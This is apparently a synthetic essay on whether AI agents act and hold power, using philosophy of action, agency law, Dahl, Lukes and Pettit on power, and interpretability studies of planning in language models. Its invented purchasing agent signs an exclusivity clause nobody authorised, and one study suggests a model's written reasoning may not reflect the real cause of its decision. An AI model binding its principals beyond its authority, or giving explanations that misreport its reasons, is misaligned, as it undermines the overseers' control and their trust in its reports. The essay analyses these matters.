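# Agency and power in AI systems: what it means for an AI to act, and how acting relates to shaping outcomes

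## What agents, actions and power are

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is the capacity to act or the exercise of that capacity. Power, in its widest sense, is the capacity to bring about outcomes. Agency and power are closely related because people mostly bring about outcomes by acting, and many writers on power assume that whoever has it can also act. That assumption is worth examining for AI systems. Companies now sell software they call "agents", which books trips, writes computer code and spends its users' money. People disagree about whether such systems act in the sense that a person does, and about whether their influence on people is their own power or belongs to those who built and deployed them.

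Part of the trouble is that at least four groups of specialists use the word "agent" to mean different things.

### Four uses of "agent"

Philosophers start by distinguishing actions from things that merely happen. If a gust of wind knocks you down and you get up again, the fall happened to you, while getting up is something you did (Ferrero, *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, 2022). An agent is anything that can do things in this sense, even if it isn't doing anything now, so someone who has fainted is still an agent. Someone whose arm jerks in a spasm is also an agent, but not the agent of that movement. The distinction matters because people treat the two kinds of event differently. For example, you can ask a person who is chasing you to justify the chase, but it makes no sense to ask a flying ball to justify its movement.

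Agency, in its usual sense, is tied to doing things on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry also records a much looser sense, in which anything that causes a change is an agent because it acts on something. Ferrero thinks that defining agency as "making things happen" is too broad, because the definition would cover the sun causing sunburn and vinegar curdling milk.

In a stock example, you intentionally turn on the light at home and unintentionally alert a burglar you didn't know was there. On the view that Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson made standard in the 1950s and 1960s, alerting the burglar is still something you did. Turning on the light and alerting the burglar are two descriptions of one event, and an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. Alvin Goldman later counted them as two actions, with turning on the light "generating"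 the alerting. On both views, alerting the burglar counts as something you did because you turned on the light on purpose.

Now suppose that a spasm throws your arm against the switch. The light frightens the burglar as before, but this time nobody has done anything, and his fright is merely an effect of the spasm. On the standard conception, then, an unintended result counts as somebody's doing only if it comes from something they did intentionally. Something that could never act intentionally would never act at all, however much it caused. Some critics of this conception think that simple organisms act without any mental picture of a goal, and there is a further dispute about what makes an action intentional.

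Lawyers use the word differently, to mean a person who acts for another person. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other consents. *4.4 Agent and Principal*, from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, also defines an agent as a person. That person need not be human, since a company can be an agent, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out. The burglar is an agent in the philosopher's sense, but not in the legal sense unless he works for someone.

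In law, an agent's acts change the principal's legal position. When an authorised buyer signs an order, for example, the employer owes the money. The scope of the agent's authority is therefore important, but principals rarely spell it out in full. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a boss who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m., says that it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and picks up the phone. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services at $100 and $75. The boss never approved the most expensive courier, but the assistant probably had authority to use it, because a reasonable person in the assistant's position would have thought so.

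Economists use the terms "principal" and "agent" more loosely than lawyers do. In economics, a principal is anyone who relies on someone else, the agent, to get something done. The theory covers what goes wrong when the agent knows more than the principal or has different interests. Kolt (2026) applies both this theory and the legal doctrine of agency to AI. He doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on systems that make hard-to-interpret decisions at great speed and scale.

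In AI textbooks, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines a *rational* agent as one that chooses the action with the best expected score on some performance measure, given everything it has perceived so far and whatever knowledge its makers built in. Being an agent doesn't require a mind or anyone's consent, so a smart thermostat qualifies. Designers use "action" to mean an output that reaches the world, and the range of possible actions depends on what they connected. In an example that Desai and Riedl borrow from the textbook, a chess program that can only move pieces will try to win by moving pieces, while one with a wider range of actions might take extra computing time or distract its opponent.

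Software companies use the word "agent" more narrowly. According to Blycha and colleagues, engineers expect an AI agent to plan, work without step-by-step human control, and pursue a goal with little intervention. For example, an AI agent books an itinerary that a chatbot would only suggest. A system that fits this description may or may not be an agent in the philosopher's sense.

### How an AI agent runs, and one that buys

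In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, explains the loop inside the company's coding software and says that every AI agent has the same kind of loop at its core. An ordinary program, called the harness, assembles a text containing standing instructions, a description of the available tools, and the user's request, and sends it to a language model. The model reads the text as tokens, which are numbers that stand for fragments of text, and produces more tokens, which are converted back into text. This output is either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command and return the result. The harness, not the model, carries out the request, adds the result to the end of the text, and sends the whole text to the model again. This repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model produces a message instead of a tool request,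 and control returns to the user. When the text grows too long, the harness in Bolin's system replaces it with a shorter version.

Suppose a factory that makes water pumps uses such a loop to buy its supplies. The system's instructions are to keep the factory stocked with parts at the lowest cost. Its tools let it read suppliers' offers, send messages, sign orders and pay up to €50,000 an order from the firm's account. Saying that this purchasing agent "negotiates" is shorthand for the cycle of text and tool calls, and leaves open whether it acts. The example is invented but plausible. Desai and Riedl recount an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had an AI agent run a small shop. The agent turned down good offers, fell for tricks about stocking tungsten cubes and sold goods at a loss.

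One Tuesday the purchasing agent processes three offers for shaft seals. It sends one supplier a counter-offer, obtains a 6 percent reduction, orders 20,000 seals and pays €38,000. The signed order form goes out with a clause that commits the factory to buy seals only from that supplier for two years, although nobody at the factory ever mentioned exclusivity. A rival supplier, which has just lost its largest customer, shuts a production line.

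| What happened | Philosopher | Lawyer | AI textbook | Software company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-offer and payment | Actions, if the system can act on purpose; otherwise effects of what people did | The factory's acts, with software as its tool | Actions: outputs that depend on what the system perceived | Actions: tool calls in the log |
| Exclusivity clause | An unintentional action at most, and only if signing was intentional | Open: the rules on authority assume a person | Part of the act of signing; a fault only if it lowers the score | Part of a tool call, perhaps an error |
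| Rival closes a line | Like alerting the burglar: an unintentional action, if the system acts at all | No act on the factory's behalf | A change in the surroundings | No tool call, so no action |

The exclusivity clause shows how awkwardly the legal rules fit software. A human purchasing officer who signed it would bind the factory if she reasonably believed she had the authority, or if the factory had led the supplier to think so. Desai and Riedl argue that software cannot consent to serve anyone, so the purchasing agent is a tool and the test for a human officer cannot be applied to it. Treating the agent as a tool does not free the factory from responsibility. Air Canada argued that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own statements, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible, as both Blycha and colleagues and Desai and Riedl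 report.

Everything in the philosopher's column is conditional, unlike the two engineering columns, because engineers decide in advance which outputs to call actions. An engineer and a philosopher could therefore agree on everything that happened that Tuesday and still disagree on whether the purchasing agent performed any action.

### Power to and power over

Writers on power distinguish the power to do something from power over somebody. Power to is the capacity to bring about outcomes. Power over is the capacity to affect what other people do, can do or want. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, treats the second as a case of the first, and this seems right: power over a person that enabled its holder neither to obtain nor to prevent anything would not be power. Like agency, power can exist unused. Theorists have a name, the "exercise fallacy", for the mistake of seeing it only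 where someone visibly exerts it. The purchasing agent can spend €50,000 on a Sunday when it buys nothing, and its hold on the suppliers does not lapse between orders. (Calling that hold "its" is provisional, since the factory has a claim to it as well.)

Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) defines A's power over B as the extent to which A can make B do what B would not have done otherwise. Political scientists still tend to start from this definition, which Dahl drew from two cases. In the first, a man on a street corner commands all drivers to keep to the right, and they do. He has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. In the second, a policeman has power over drivers because he makes them turn when they would have gone straight on.

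Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, also put a number on it. Let p₁ be the probability that B does the thing if A makes some move, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A makes no move. The amount of power is

M = p₁ − p₂

Dahl measures A's power over another person by M, the amount by which A's action changes the probability that the person does something. For example, a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request from his professor leaves that chance unchanged, M is zero. If a threat to fail him raises it to 99 in 100, M is 0.98. M means little alone, so Dahl wanted it accompanied by the scope of the power (which responses A can produce), its base (the resources A can draw on) and its means (the threats or promises that use those resources).

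The purchasing agent fits this scheme. Suppose the seal supplier would cut its price by 6 percent with probability 0.05 if left alone, and with probability 0.65 after a counter-offer. Then M is 0.6, and the scope is price cuts. The means is a message that mentions a cheaper rival. The base is the factory's order book and bank balance, neither of which belongs to the software. Dahl also advises checking who moved first. He describes a company president whose new policies are all obeyed at once. An investigator then finds that the head of the sales department had suggested each one to him beforehand. A purchasing manager who approves whatever the AI agent drafts may be in that president's position.

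Dahl limited the relation to people and human groups because he thought these gave him enough to study, so the purchasing agent cannot be A under his definition. But M can be calculated without this restriction, and without assuming that A intends the result. Dahl counts it as negative power when a father's request to mow the lawn reliably sends his son off swimming. The philosopher John Searle's definition, which Parietti quotes as an improvement on Dahl's, requires that A be able to get the other person *intentionally* to do what A wants. On this definition, a system without wants or intentions could not have power over anyone, whatever the value of M.

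Parietti's main objection to both definitions is that they are circular, because "can" already means "has the power to". The objection is logically fair, but a test for detecting power can be useful even if it doesn't define power. A more practical problem with looking for changed responses is that some forms of power leave no contest to observe.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this objection in 1962. They argued that the powerful often prevail before any dispute begins, by confining decisions to "safe" issues and keeping the rest off the agenda. Someone in a dominant position may not even have to act. Suppose that the purchasing agent accepts offers only through a web form, with boxes for price, quantity and delivery date. Several small suppliers resent having to wait ninety days for their money, but the form has no box for payment terms, and messages sent any other way go unread.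 No argument about payment ever takes place, so a researcher who measured M for price negotiations would not detect the problem. If an engineer at the factory designed the form, this power can be traced to her and her employer. If the AI agent came up with the form in its own search for cheap offers, it is harder to say whose agenda it is.

Those suppliers at least have a grievance. Steven Lukes argued in 1974 that power can also prevent grievances from forming, by shaping how people see their options and so what they want. Suppose the purchasing agent sends each supplier a monthly score, which is higher for those who never query an invoice. After some years, the owners take pride in their scores, think of ninety-day payment as normal and would be embarrassed to ask for thirty. For Lukes, this can be power even if nobody planned it, and a score introduced merely to save paperwork could have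 the same result. Such power is hard to detect, because suppliers whose wants have changed in this way look just like suppliers who are content with a fair bargain. We can't observe what they would have wanted without the scores, which we would need to know to tell them apart.

Philip Pettit argues that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. In remarks published in the magazine Persuasion, he recalls the Roman example of a slave whose master is gentle and so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The slave does more or less as he pleases but is still unfree, because he has a master. In 1997, Pettit named the corresponding ideal "freedom as non-domination". *Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes a definition under which one party has dominating power over another to the extent that it is able to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that are open to the other.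 This definition does not require actual interference. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) applies the idea to AI systems that only give advice.

A small supplier sells four-fifths of its output to the pump factory. The purchasing agent could drop it tomorrow without giving a reason, and the supplier could not appeal. Under Pettit's definition, the supplier is dominated even though the agent has never dropped it, orders regularly and writes courteously. Training the model to be more considerate would not change that, just as a master's good temper does not free a slave. A contract that required notice and reasons would help. A fixed public rule for choosing suppliers would also help up to a point, though the factory could rewrite the rule overnight.

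*Does a Mugger Dominate?* raises a problem for the definition. Any strong stranger on a dark street has the capacity to rob a passer-by. If that capacity is enough for domination, then almost everyone dominates almost everyone, which is much too broad. If domination begins only when the mugger strikes, it is no different from interference. The objection has less force when the exposure is lasting. A firm that sells the factory one box of bolts a year is rather like the passer-by, because it is exposed only briefly. The small supplier cannot leave, and it stays dependent for as long as it needs the orders.

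It is still unsettled whether the purchasing agent itself dominates the supplier or only the factory does, because of two disagreements. One is about what acting requires. Acting might require a mind with beliefs and desires, or a living body with something at stake. Or it might require only goal-directedness, meaning behaviour that changes with circumstances so as to keep bringing about a certain result. A purchasing agent that finds a new supplier whenever a delivery fails is goal-directed in this sense, but people disagree about whether that is enough for it to count as acting.

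The other disagreement is about whether only agents can have power. Searle's definition implies that they alone can, while Dahl's calculation applies equally well to things that never intend anything. If only agents can have power and the purchasing agent is not one, then the pressure the suppliers feel is the power of some person or organisation, and we have to find out whose. If power does not require agency, the purchasing agent itself could have power over the suppliers, even if it has never acted on them in the philosopher's sense.

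## The view that acting requires a mind or a living body

The purchasing agent may have performed no action at all when it ordered 20,000 shaft seals on that Tuesday. Some philosophers would say it did not act, because it has no beliefs or desires. Others would say so because the software is not a living thing, or anything like one, and has nothing at stake. These two reasons are independent and can lead to opposite conclusions. A bacterium, for example, has no beliefs, but many who hold the biological view count it as an agent.

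### Beliefs and desires as causes

Anscombe and Davidson's view of the burglar case ties all action to intention. They also held that acting intentionally means acting for a reason. Davidson took a reason to be a pair of mental states, a desire for some end and a belief that the action will bring it about, and he held that this pair must cause the action.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either reason would make sense of the trip, but suppose he went only for the haircut. Davidson's explanation is that, of the two desires, only the one for a haircut caused him to go. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes need another way to distinguish the reason Larry acted on from the one he merely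 had. Some look at what he would have done in other circumstances, such as if Gus had stopped selling soda.

At its core, what philosophers call the standard theory says that an event is an intentional action if beliefs and desires that make sense of it from the agent's point of view cause it in the right way. Davidson himself showed why "in the right way" matters with the example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hands loosen. His belief and desire gave him a reason to loosen his grip and also caused his hands to loosen, but he did not let go on purpose, or even perform an action.

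Philosophers call this deviant causation. It can also happen after a real action, between the action and its result. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired intentionally, but most people would hesitate to say that he killed intentionally, since the pigs were not part of his plan.

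Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Alfred Mele suggests that the intention must cause the movement directly, with no attack of nerves in between. Others require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who meant to let go would open his hands wider if the rope were sticky, and would do something else if he noticed a safety latch fastened to his hips. The unnerved climber's hands would not adjust in these ways. Harry Frankfurt argued that action depends on the agent guiding the movement as it happens, whatever happened beforehand. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out "the right way" completely.

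The purchasing agent is fairly sensitive to changes in its circumstances. If a payment fails because the supplier has changed banks, it can look up the new details and pay again. But the standard theory also requires that beliefs and desires guide the agent's behavior, and well-guided behavior alone doesn't prove that they do.

The theory requires functional organisation, meaning states that play the roles of belief and desire and would cause the right behaviour in the right way. It doesn't require consciousness or a living body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson allowed that a cook might add spice to a stew intentionally without being aware of his reasons, provided he would have reasoned that way had he been aware of them. Davidson did think that only human beings have beliefs and desires, but his reason was that having them requires competence in a language.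 Language models may seem to meet that requirement because they produce fluent text, although he might not have accepted this as competence.

### Caring about one's motives and sticking to plans

Other philosophers think this leaves out what is special about human agency. Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons, unlike other agents, care about which of their desires move them. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to be moved by that desire. This desire about a desire is a second-order desire. When a person wants a certain desire to move her, Frankfurt says she identifies with that desire.

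Michael Bratman's account of agency centres on planning. I may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, and still never go. I go once I form an intention, which settles whether I will go and controls what I do next. Bratman later added self-governing policies, which are standing commitments about which desires to treat as reasons. Someone might have a policy of giving no weight to anger when answering letters. Such policies help make a person the same agent over time, and she can reconsider them.

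The purchasing agent has something that looks like a policy. The instruction to buy at the lowest cost comes first in the text each time the loop runs, and it determines which features of an offer matter. But an engineer could replace it with an instruction to buy from the nearest supplier. The system would follow the new instruction just as steadily, and it need not object to the change or even notice it. On Bratman's account, it is therefore hard to see the old instruction as the system's own commitment.

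However, the system may still act even if it fails this test. Mele points out that a person who acts on a desire she disowns is still acting, though in a defective way. For example, a reluctant smoker still acts when she lights a cigarette. Frankfurt and Bratman describe a richer kind of agency than intentional action requires.

### The bacterium as a model agent

The biological version of the view starts from much simpler creatures. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) collects definitions of an agent from robotics, AI and biology. It finds that they share the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment, and it draws three conditions for agency from this idea.

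The individuality condition requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. A living cell, by contrast, produces the membrane that separates it from the water outside, whether or not anyone observes it.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what it does. This is harder to pin down than it sounds. Energy won't serve as the test, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor will statistical measures of influence, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it go through nearly the same motions. Barandiaran and colleagues settled on modulation, meaning that the agent changes the terms of its own interaction with the world. Let S be the state of the system and E the state of the environment. Each affects the other, under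 a set of conditions Q:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

So far the relation is symmetrical. During some interval T, however, the system alters p, a subset of those conditions:

Δp = H_T(S)

The diver uses her muscles to launch herself off the rock, and gravity then pulls her down, whereas the person who falls did nothing to launch himself.

The last condition, normativity, is that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the patient's body, but they aren't attempts at anything. A bacterium's standard comes from its need to keep itself going. Sugar is good for it and poison is bad, whatever an observer thinks, because its chemistry would run down without sugar and poison would break it up. When it swims towards sugar, it meets all three conditions without needing a mental picture of sugar.

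On this account, life is sufficient but not necessary for agency. Other self-sustaining networks could also qualify, possibly including habits that survive only through being exercised. Systems that merely optimise a function somebody else has fixed do not qualify, which excludes most machine learning.

In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros applied the three conditions to language models. The table shows their verdict alongside four from the earlier paper.

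| Case | Individuality | Source of the interaction | Norm of its own | Action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits it | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model producing text | No | Partly | No | No |

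They argue that a language model fails on individuality because people and other machines make and maintain it. It is even unclear whether the individual would be the hardware, the stored network or the text passing through. It fails on normativity because engineers chose the error function that shaped it, and because it is never in danger of falling apart if it performs badly.

Barandiaran and Almendros concede that memory, tools and a loop bring a language model closer to meeting the asymmetry condition. A bare model only responds to a prompt, but these additions make it more of a source of what happens. They compare it to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and directs himself with notes and photographs. The purchasing agent's harness similarly feeds the record of earlier steps back to the model. They still deny that such a system is an agent, because it fails the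 other two conditions. They call language models "interlocutor automata", machines that can converse and carry out tasks whose purposes come from human texts and human training.

Some of their evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. They treat a model's failure to realise its mistakes unless someone prompts it as a sign that it lacks norms. But when the model runs in a loop, a bank's refusal can serve as the prompt, and the purchasing agent will correct the order with no person involved. They could fairly answer that nothing happens to the software if the factory runs out of seals. A human purchasing officer who follows her employer's rules and has no interest in pumps might seem to be in the same position. The 2009 paper accounts for her by allowing norms from outside if the individual takes them on and success or failure affects her, as it would if she could lose her job or her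 reputation.

So the argument rests mostly on having something at stake, and it is not obvious why acting should require that. A critic could say that the three conditions describe what it takes to be alive, or to have interests. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, offer an account that requires neither life nor consciousness. They define an agent as a system that things can be "up to", and whose behavior reflects what it has learned as an individual. It is up to a cat whether to push a glass off the table, but not whether to shed hair. They concluded that the language models of the time were not agents, though they thought that adding memory and tools might eventually produce one. They also hold that single-celled organisms merely follow the dispositions of their kind, so the bacterium, the biological view's model agent, would fail their test.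 I take this as a reason not to rely too heavily on intuitions about bacteria.

### From missing minds to missing agency

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) briefly argues against AI agency. Philosophers commonly understand agency as intentional action, explained by an agent's mental states and its capacity to act for reasons. AI systems "are not known to have mental states as historically discussed", which the paper takes to suggest that AI agents lack the fundamental characteristics of genuine agency. The paper mainly argues that the risks grow as people give up control, and it finds no common philosophical ground for treating agency as a benefit that might offset those risks.

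One can question whether acting requires mental states, since much of what people do, such as driving a familiar road or improvising jazz, seems to need no mental picture of each move beforehand. Defenders of the standard theory reply that such skills usually serve longer-term intentions. They can also grant that bacteria act in a basic way and say that the theory covers only intentional agency. Dropping the requirement for mental states does little to support the claim that the purchasing agent acts, because the best-developed account of agency without mental representation is the biological one, and software doesn't meet its conditions either. Software could more easily meet a requirement for goal-directedness without self-maintenance, but supporters of the biological view will not accept that as enough for agency.

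The premise about AI systems is weaker, because not knowing whether they have mental states doesn't show that they have none. If the intentional stance is right that ascribing beliefs and desires is justified whenever it yields good predictions, many AI systems already qualify. Most defenders of the standard theory also require internal states that actually represent the world and the goal, and that combine as premises in reasoning. Whether AI systems have such states is partly an empirical question, which Mitchell and colleagues do not investigate. Their definition of AI agents raises the question because it describes software that can create plans to fit its context, and planning is central to Bratman's account, which they cite to support the opposite view. Software plans may be only lists of steps, but that objection needs an explanation of what else a plan involves.

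The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that the way a system learns can make it an agent. In supervised learning, the trainer compares each output with a correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the system receives rewards, and an output can be valuable because of what it leads to later. Both kinds of system learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs, which meets a criterion for agency that Butlin takes from Fred Dretske. But *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) argues that only reinforcement learning produces systems that exploit the effects of their outputs on later inputs to do well over a whole episode. Butlin therefore counts these systems as agents, and systems trained only by supervised learning as non-agents. Some reinforcement learning systems also use a model of their environment to search forward through possible moves before making one. *Reinforcement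 learning and artificial agency* (2023) argues that these systems are capable of something that one may reasonably call action for reasons.

This comes close to the standard theory. The system's model of the environment functions as its beliefs, and the value it assigns to outcomes functions as its desires. The biological objection is that engineers fixed the reward. But the source of the reward doesn't matter under Butlin's criterion, which concerns what the outputs are sensitive to.

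It is less clear how Butlin's argument applies to the purchasing agent. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in human text, which resembles supervised learning. They usually then add reinforcement learning, rewarding good answers or good chains of reasoning. A model rewarded for success over many steps looks more like the agents Butlin describes than a model trained only to predict text does. But a written comparison of three offers does not prove that the model used forward search, because it could have written the comparison without using it to choose.

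### Looking for plans inside language models

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have begun to test whether models have plans that shape their outputs. In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the next line with "rabbit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported that the researchers found possible rhymes already active inside the model at the break between the lines, though they had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought. When they altered the internal representations of these rhymes, both the final word and the words leading up to it changed.

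The alteration matters because a network may never use the information that researchers find in it. Researchers often look for information by training a probe, a small program that reads the network's internal state. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far ahead, although the task needs no planning. Hanna and Ameisen therefore count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes it to produce that word and suitable words on the way. Davidson similarly argued, about Larry's haircut, that a state is not the reason for a behaviour merely because it fits the behaviour.

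Their main experiment used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model needs some representation of "accountant" before it writes the article. They tested five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest produced "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always chose "a". The researchers then used a second network to break the models' internal activity into features, each of which ideally responds to a single concept. Some features for words like "accountant" were active before the article appeared. Setting these to zero made the models worse at producing "an". Multiplying them by five helped in cases where the models had failed, but multiplying random features did not.

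This is good causal evidence, but the plan reaches only a couple of words ahead. Hanna and Ameisen found that when writing couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but seldom shaped the line to suit it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports a similar gap. Most of the open models it studied, including Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters, encoded information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but while writing they used the last word of the previous line instead. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, studied rhymes and question answering with different measures and reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models. The disagreement is therefore about how common such planning is and what should count as planning.

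Some of the difference may come from the tasks. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) examined artificial grammars, path-finding and ordinary text, and found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task. Models also kept information about correct continuations that they did not use. This may be a sign of choosing for a reason, which often involves alternatives, but a model could store an alternative without weighing it. Size matters too, since Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger models. Failures in small models are therefore weak evidence about the much more capable systems that companies now use as AI agents.

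*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studies a case closer to the purchasing agent: models that write out their reasoning before using a tool. It examines whether the decision to use the tool is already present internally before the reasoning starts. The researchers identified a signal associated with the decision, suppressed or injected it, and examined how the later reasoning changed. If such a signal had already settled the purchasing agent's order before the agent wrote a paragraph comparing seal suppliers, that paragraph would be a poor guide to why it bought.

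People also sometimes misreport why they acted. In experiments that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed in 1977, participants explained their behaviour with reasons that could not have been the real ones. Nisbett and Wilson did not conclude that people never act for reasons. Similarly, if an AI system reaches a decision internally before it has written out its reasoning, its written account may not report its reasons, but this doesn't show that it has none.

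None of these experiments has yet found anything much like a desire. The representation of "rabbit" shapes only one line of verse. A desire for cheap seals would have to persist across situations and lead to different behaviour as beliefs about prices changed.

### What would change a sceptic's mind

On the standard theory, a better experiment would be to look inside the purchasing agent for one state that represents supplier B as cheapest and another that represents low cost as the aim. If researchers changed only the first state, so that it represented supplier C as cheapest, the agent should order from C. If they changed only the second, so that the aim was fast delivery, price should matter much less. They would then disturb the order halfway through to see whether the same states keep guiding the behaviour or only triggered it, as the climber's thoughts did.

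If this worked across many tasks and wordings, a defender of the standard theory would have little ground for denying that the system acts intentionally. Someone could still insist on consciousness, but they would be adding a requirement to the theory. If researchers found only a patchwork of local habits that happened to produce sensible purchases, the case for denying intentional action would be much stronger. In either case, a follower of Frankfurt or Bratman asking about full-blown agency would want to see more, such as a lasting policy about which aims to pursue and the ability to reconsider that policy.

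No such result would persuade someone who holds the biological view. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran still traces agency to systems that maintain themselves, from the first protocells to human beings. Suppose the factory paid the purchasing agent a commission, made it pay for its own computing, and let it stop when the money ran out. Its purchases would then affect whether it kept running. But the stored model would remain intact on a disk after it stopped, whereas a cell's parts decay once the cell stops working. To meet the 2009 definition, a machine would have to maintain its own working parts through its own activity, and its standards of success would have to come from the need to maintain them.

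## The view that acting is the flexible pursuit of goals

Many philosophers and computer scientists think that a system acts if it pursues goals flexibly, even if it has no mind and no body that maintains itself. It can be made of silicon or cells, and an engineer can have chosen its goal. On this view, agency comes in degrees because flexibility does. The purchasing agent could have more agency than the thermostat on the factory wall and less than a human purchasing officer.

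### The intentional stance and the thermostat

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this view its best-known form. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, you work out its behaviour from its composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume that it will work as designed, as when you expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. From the intentional stance, you treat it as having beliefs and desires and predict that it will act rationally on them. Often only the intentional stance is practical. Any competent chess player can predict that a chess program will take an undefended queen, but could not feasibly calculate that move from the voltages in the program's chips.

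Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour across many situations. In his view, no deeper fact settles whether the chess program really wants the queen.

Critics object that this view counts far too many things as agents, because something qualifies whenever it is useful to describe it as having wants and beliefs. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room falls below 20°C, and you can predict this by saying that it wants the room at 20°C and believes the room is colder. You can even say that a stone rolling downhill wants to reach the bottom.

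Dennett excluded things like the stone by asking what the description adds. Saying that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there "predicts" only that it won't move, which we already knew. He accepted the thermostat as a minimal case, then imagined improving it step by step, for instance by letting it see shivering people and having it buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, fewer rival descriptions of its beliefs and desires fit what it does, but no single step turns it from a mere device into a true believer. The purchasing agent is much like the last of these thermostats.

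Another worry is that the usefulness of attributing desires to a system depends on who is predicting its behaviour. The engineer who wired the thermostat, for example, gains nothing by attributing desires to it. Dennett replied in 1991 that the intentional stance picks out patterns in behaviour that exist whether or not anyone notices them. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung makes the same claim about goals in the minimal sense.

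The purchasing agent shows such a pattern, with gaps. If a supplier raises its price by 10%, we can predict from the intentional stance that the agent will look for other offers, and it probably will. The agent's acceptance of the exclusivity clause is harder to predict this way, because a buyer who wanted the lowest cost would be unlikely to give up every rival offer for two years without asking for something in return. On Dennett's view, a few such failures don't show that the agent has no goals, because people with goals also sign bad contracts.

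Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied this approach to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). Their question is hard to answer because several goals fit much of what a chatbot writes. Dung suggests that the best goal to attribute to large language models is predicting text accurately. This fits a model that has only had its initial training, but once developers have rewarded it for answers that people rate highly, a different goal may predict its behavior better. If a user's question is full of spelling mistakes, an accurate continuation might contain more of them, but a chatbot normally answers with correct spelling. The goal of helping the user predicts this, and so does the goal of getting the user's approval. To tell those two goals apart, you would need cases in which the helpful answer is unwelcome.

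### Agency as a profile

Dung agrees with Dennett that predictable goal pursuit matters, but thinks agency involves much more. He describes a system by its position on five dimensions, the first of which is goal-directedness. In the minimal sense, a goal-directed system keeps seeking out or maintaining certain states when something disturbs them. Bacteria and many chess programs qualify. A pocket calculator does not, because saying it wants to get its sums right adds nothing to our predictions.

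A more demanding kind of goal-directedness requires a system to represent how good an outcome is and which actions lead to it. Psychologists test animals for this by devaluing an outcome. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unappealing. If the rat presses less, its behaviour depended on the value of the food, whereas a rat that goes on pressing was acting from habit.

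Dung's second dimension is autonomy, which requires a system to start its own activity and, at higher levels, to learn for itself. The third is efficacy, the ability to affect the world without someone else stepping in. The fourth is planning, the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time. The fifth, which he calls intentionality, is acting for reasons. He sets a high bar for this. A system meets it if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them, though he leaves open whether something less would be enough. Butlin thinks some reinforcement learning systems act for reasons, but Dung credits them only with the demanding kind of goal-directedness. On Dung's account, then, having a mind like ours is one way to have more agency, but agency doesn't require it.

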